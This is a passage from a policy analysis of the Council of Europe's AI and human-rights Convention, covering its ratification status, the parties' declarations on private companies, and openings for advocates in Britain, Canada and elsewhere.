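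The industry did some of its lobbying outside Strasbourg. In their 24 January 2024 letter to Blinken, SIIA (2024) and two other American trade groups also warned that binding rules could conflict with AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. They pointed to an EU competition law under which five of the six companies singled out for special rules were American. The groups were asking the US government to keep a position it already held, which is much easier than persuading a government to change one.

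### Access, timing and the choice of demands

Advocates clearly had less information and time because they were excluded from the drafting group. The March letter, for example, cited the public draft from December and took no position on the new opt-out clauses in the version prepared for the final plenary. Observers may well have known about those clauses by then, but confidentiality would have made it hard to consult 92 organisations on a response.

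It is less certain that seats in the drafting group would have changed the clause on companies. The groups had asked, at a minimum, to watch in silence, and governments' positions depended heavily on their own laws. Observers might still have learned sooner which compromises were possible and which delegations supported them. Without seats, the groups' obvious allies to ask for information were the four member states that had spoken up for closer observation and the EU bodies in the Commission's delegation. The public record does not show how much advocates used these contacts.

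The campaign started early enough, with a first joint statement a year before the deadlock of January 2024, but only seven organisations signed it. By the time 92 had signed the March letter, governments were mainly discussing what form an exemption should take. A larger coalition in early 2023 might have made it harder for governments to drop the original wording, but this is speculation, since the American legal position would have been the same.

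None of the three gains credited to advocates required a major negotiating party to give up a central position, whereas the two demands in the March letter did. But three gains are too few to establish a rule, and it is uncertain whether advocates brought them about.

The groups' clearest missed opportunity may have been to offer a public fallback on companies, as they had on national security. They could have proposed the strict opt-out that Ævarsdóttir would have accepted, or the exception for the United States that campaigners suggested to Blinken, but in the March letter they asked only for equal coverage. A public fallback can weaken the main demand, so they may have had good reason to leave it out, or may have offered one privately. They could also have given a sympathetic delegation the wording of a strict opt-out to propose if equal coverage failed.

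## What governments did with the choice, and where advocates can still act

By late November 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature, the Convention did not yet bind anyone. The Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories in October: 15 member states of the Council of Europe, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only two of them had ratified it, the EU on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The Council of Europe's list for November showed no further change in the treaty's status as of the 26th.

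### The missing ratifications

The EU counts towards the five ratifications the Convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. Three more governments have to ratify, and at least two of them must be members. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last of the three ratified in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

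The way the EU joined makes the target harder to reach. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission argued that only the EU could become a party, because the treaty overlaps so heavily with the AI Act. France and Germany therefore can't supply a missing ratification, although both belong to the Council of Europe. The two missing ratifications must come from the 18 other members outside the EU, all of which have signed except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey.

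The treaty is not yet in force, although some websites report that it is. An August 2025 update to an article by Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, gives the date of entry into force as 1 November 2025 and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. None of the three had ratified it a year later, and France has not signed. An advocate who repeats the claim to a minister will be accusing the government of breaching duties it does not yet have.

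### What the declarations promise

Three signatories had filed a declaration on companies by October 2026.

| Party | When it declared | Choice | Measures named | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | September 2024, on signing | Full application | None | No |
| Ukraine | May 2025, on signing | Other appropriate measures | None | No |
| EU | May 2026, on ratifying | Full application | The AI Act; other EU law "may also apply" | Yes |

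Norway's declaration is a single sentence applying Chapters II to VI to "activities of private actors", with no limit on the kind of activity. Ukraine's declaration only repeats the wording of the second option. It names no law, regulator or industry code, so Ukrainians have nothing specific to hold their government to.

The EU's declaration is more informative than either, but narrower than Norway's. It covers private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It does not mention design or development, which the Convention treats as part of an AI system's lifecycle. It also seems to leave out systems that companies build in Europe and sell only elsewhere. The AI Act still affects some design decisions, because companies must meet its requirements before they sell a high-risk system.

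Bosnia and Herzegovina made no declaration when it signed in December 2025. Article 3 required one by the time it ratified, but the notice of its ratification doesn't mention one, so it is unclear whether the government made it. Advocates should ask the Council of Europe's treaty office whether it did, because other governments could treat a missing declaration as a precedent if nobody challenges it.

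### What it means for the EU to rely on the AI Act

People in the EU gain few new protections from the declaration. Under the Commission's proposal, the EU implements the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The Commission wrote that the Act covers the Convention's principles and obligations "to a large extent", and that EU rules on discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising and defective products complement it. A campaigner in Paris who thinks the Convention requires more of companies than EU law does would have to persuade EU lawmakers, since France is not a party.

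The EU's promise also depends on the Act's timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, beyond their original start date of August 2026. If the Convention took effect before those rules did, the EU would be claiming to apply it in full through a law whose main duties on companies had not started.

However, the declaration gives advocates an argument against weakening the Act. Once the Convention is in force, the EU could not cut its rules for companies below the standard in Chapters II to VI without breaking its commitment or publicly amending its declaration. The argument is limited by the loose wording of those chapters, but it would put the burden on the Commission to explain how a weaker Act still met each duty.

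### What the concession has bought so far

Five governments reportedly threatened to stay out of the treaty over its coverage of companies. All five have since signed it, but as of October 2026 none had ratified it or declared how it would cover companies.

The United States signed the Convention in September 2024 under President Biden and remains a signatory. If a president submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it, which looks unlikely. In a June 2026 House of Lords exchange, published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one member described the Americans as "showing a preference not for international regulation but to lead the world". This is a British politician's impression, not a statement of American policy, but it is consistent with two years without ratification.

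So far, the EU has accepted the treaty's rules for companies, which it could also have done under a much stricter text. The governments that wanted flexibility have accepted nothing binding. Ukraine, which was not among the five, is the only government known to have used the second option.

There is still a reasonable case for the concession. Treaties are slow, and even the EU, which had a suitable law in place before it signed, took 20 months to ratify. If the United Kingdom, Canada or Japan joins, the full Convention will apply to its public authorities. The Commission valued the treaty partly because it can reach countries that the AI Act can't. The Parliamentary Assembly's report expressed regret about the unequal treatment of companies but counted that global reach as part of the treaty's added value. A government can also strengthen its declaration later without reopening the text.

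These benefits are all in the future, while the weaker clause is already in the treaty. Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends mostly on whether the governments that asked for flexibility ratify. If by 2030 the only parties are the EU and a few of its neighbours, most of which might have accepted full coverage as the default, the exchange will have been a poor one.

### Britain, Canada and Switzerland

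The United Kingdom signed on the first day without a declaration on companies, and ministers have avoided giving a date for ratification. In February 2026, Lord Clement-Jones asked when the government would ratify the treaty and how it would implement it. Lord Leong replied for the government by listing the international bodies Britain works with, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). A peer asked again in June, quoting the government's own statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification. The minister replied that the Convention is "flexible" and gives states "broad discretion", including to use "sector-led regulation", according to Westminster Brief.

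That reply sounds like preparation for the second option, but it does not commit the government to that option, since a country that declares full application may also rely on separate regulators for each sector. The prime minister has since changed, so an advocate could fairly ask the question again.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has given advocates a good reason to ask for full application. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found British law on AI "patchy and confused" and objected that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee's press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that regulators can't test systems before release or keep dangerous ones off the market. Ministers would struggle to present existing law as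 an "appropriate measure" when the committee has found that it leaves people unprotected.

Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee called for an AI Bill that would give full effect to the Convention. It would require due diligence from companies throughout the supply chain, prior approval for high-risk systems and disclosure when AI significantly affects people. Britain could then declare full application through its own statute, much as the EU did through the AI Act.

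The government had two months to respond. The deadline passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, and the group wrote with others to the Prime Minister and the AI minister. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law. This is an odd reason for delay, because the UK signed a binding international agreement on AI in 2024 and has not ratified it.

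Canada signed in February 2025 and Switzerland in March 2025, and neither has made a declaration on companies. Canadian campaigners, who opposed the exemption for companies in 2024, can now ask the government not to use it. They also need to ask about the federal clause, because provinces regulate most private employment in Canada, and even a declaration of full application could leave much hiring software to them. The clause should matter less in Switzerland, where employment and contract law are mainly federal.

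### Before a government ratifies

The national declaration comes first, and the government decides it, usually through the foreign ministry and the department that handles AI. Advocates have been asking for full application since the treaty was adopted. A week after adoption, the Forum on Information and Democracy's *The Forum welcomes the first ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024) called on signatories to apply it to companies. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* publicised the Parliamentary Assembly's appeal to member states to apply the treaty in full and report accordingly to the Conference of the Parties. In 2025 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* urged Britain to ratify promptly and adopt rules for both the public and private sectors.

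Advocates can make the request more specific by copying Norway's sentence. If a government insists on other appropriate measures, they can ask it to name those measures in the declaration, along with the regulator responsible for each, and to commit to reviewing its choice by a fixed date. If a declaration relies on industry codes, they can quote the Parliamentary Assembly, which concluded in earlier work on AI, reproduced by CAIDP, that principles and policies companies adopt voluntarily are "not adequate and sufficient tools to regulate AI".

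An advocate who waits for the parliamentary vote may find that officials settled the wording of the declaration long before. Norway and Ukraine made their declarations when they signed, before any ratification debate. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) already contained the wording of the EU's final declaration in July 2025, ten months before ratification. The time to ask for a draft is therefore when the government announces that it intends to ratify.

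Parliament usually decides the next step. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but it could only accept or reject the agreement. In Britain, the government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. Members cannot rewrite a declaration under either procedure, but they can make their support conditional on one, and they have more control over any domestic law needed to carry out the treaty.

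Members could ask for a table that sets each duty in Chapters II to VI beside the national law that would meet it for companies. A new law would have to cover any duty without a match. At a conference in the British parliament in December 2025, Council of Europe officials urged national parliaments to take more responsibility for AI, according to MLex's *Regulate AI to protect democracy, Council of Europe tells national parliaments* (2025).

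### After the Convention enters into force

The Conference of the Parties must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of the Convention's entry into force. Only parties decide, so the first governments to ratify will have influence out of proportion to their size. Under Article 23 of the Convention, the Conference examines the effects of declarations, makes recommendations on interpretation and can hold public hearings. Advocates can ask for observer seats, published papers and a regular hearing on how parties address companies. They lost the argument over the closed drafting group in 2022, so they have reason to ask for access before the first draft of the rules circulates.

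The voting arrangements could be contentious. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each of its countries. If the Convention started with the EU and four other parties, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes. But those four would first have to agree, because the parties must adopt the rules by consensus. If they refuse, the Commission plans to propose that EU countries join alongside the EU.

A dominant EU could help advocates who want a demanding reading of "other appropriate measures", since it has already accepted the stricter option for itself. Advocates can't expect the same help on national security. Under the proposed decision, the Commission would have to refrain from discussing the subject or taking any position on it at the Conference, so advocates would need another party to raise it.

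Article 24 requires each party to report, within two years of becoming a party, what it has done under both halves of Article 3(1). Governments write the reports, but the Conference decides their format, so the rules of procedure matter here too. A good template would require a separate account of measures for companies, listing the laws and codes a government relies on, the companies they cover and the complaints people have made. In their own countries, advocates can ask to comment on a draft and can publish their own account if the official one lacks detail. If the Convention entered into force in April 2027, the first reports would be due by April 2029.

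Article 3 does not require a government to consult anyone before it amends its declaration. The best times to ask for full application are when a new AI law passes or when a report shows that voluntary measures have failed. In countries that already apply the treaty fully, a later government could reverse that choice by sending a letter to the Council of Europe. Advocates there can ask parliament to require its own approval for any amendment that reduces the coverage of companies.

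### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a new international agreement on AI during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims for a "Manchester Compact". Two of them concern companies directly: developers should disclose the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. These aims apply to the companies building the most advanced AI, so they would do little for someone rejected by an employer's screening software.

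The aims do not specify who would make developers comply. A government could pass a law, or it could ask companies to cooperate and count their promises as compliance. Britain now takes the second approach. The Prime Minister has asked companies to be transparent and offered them evaluations by the government's AI Security Institute. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has pointed out that the institute has no statutory power over them. If Britain postpones its own AI law until the Compact is agreed, it will be able to offer only what its existing law allows, as was true of the Americans in Strasbourg.

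Pressure for wide membership will also be at least as strong. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead this effort but needs the United States and China to join. China took no part in negotiating the Convention.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Advocates can therefore ask now whether a government that joins the Compact would have to make developers report incidents and accept independent checks, or could leave both to the companies.
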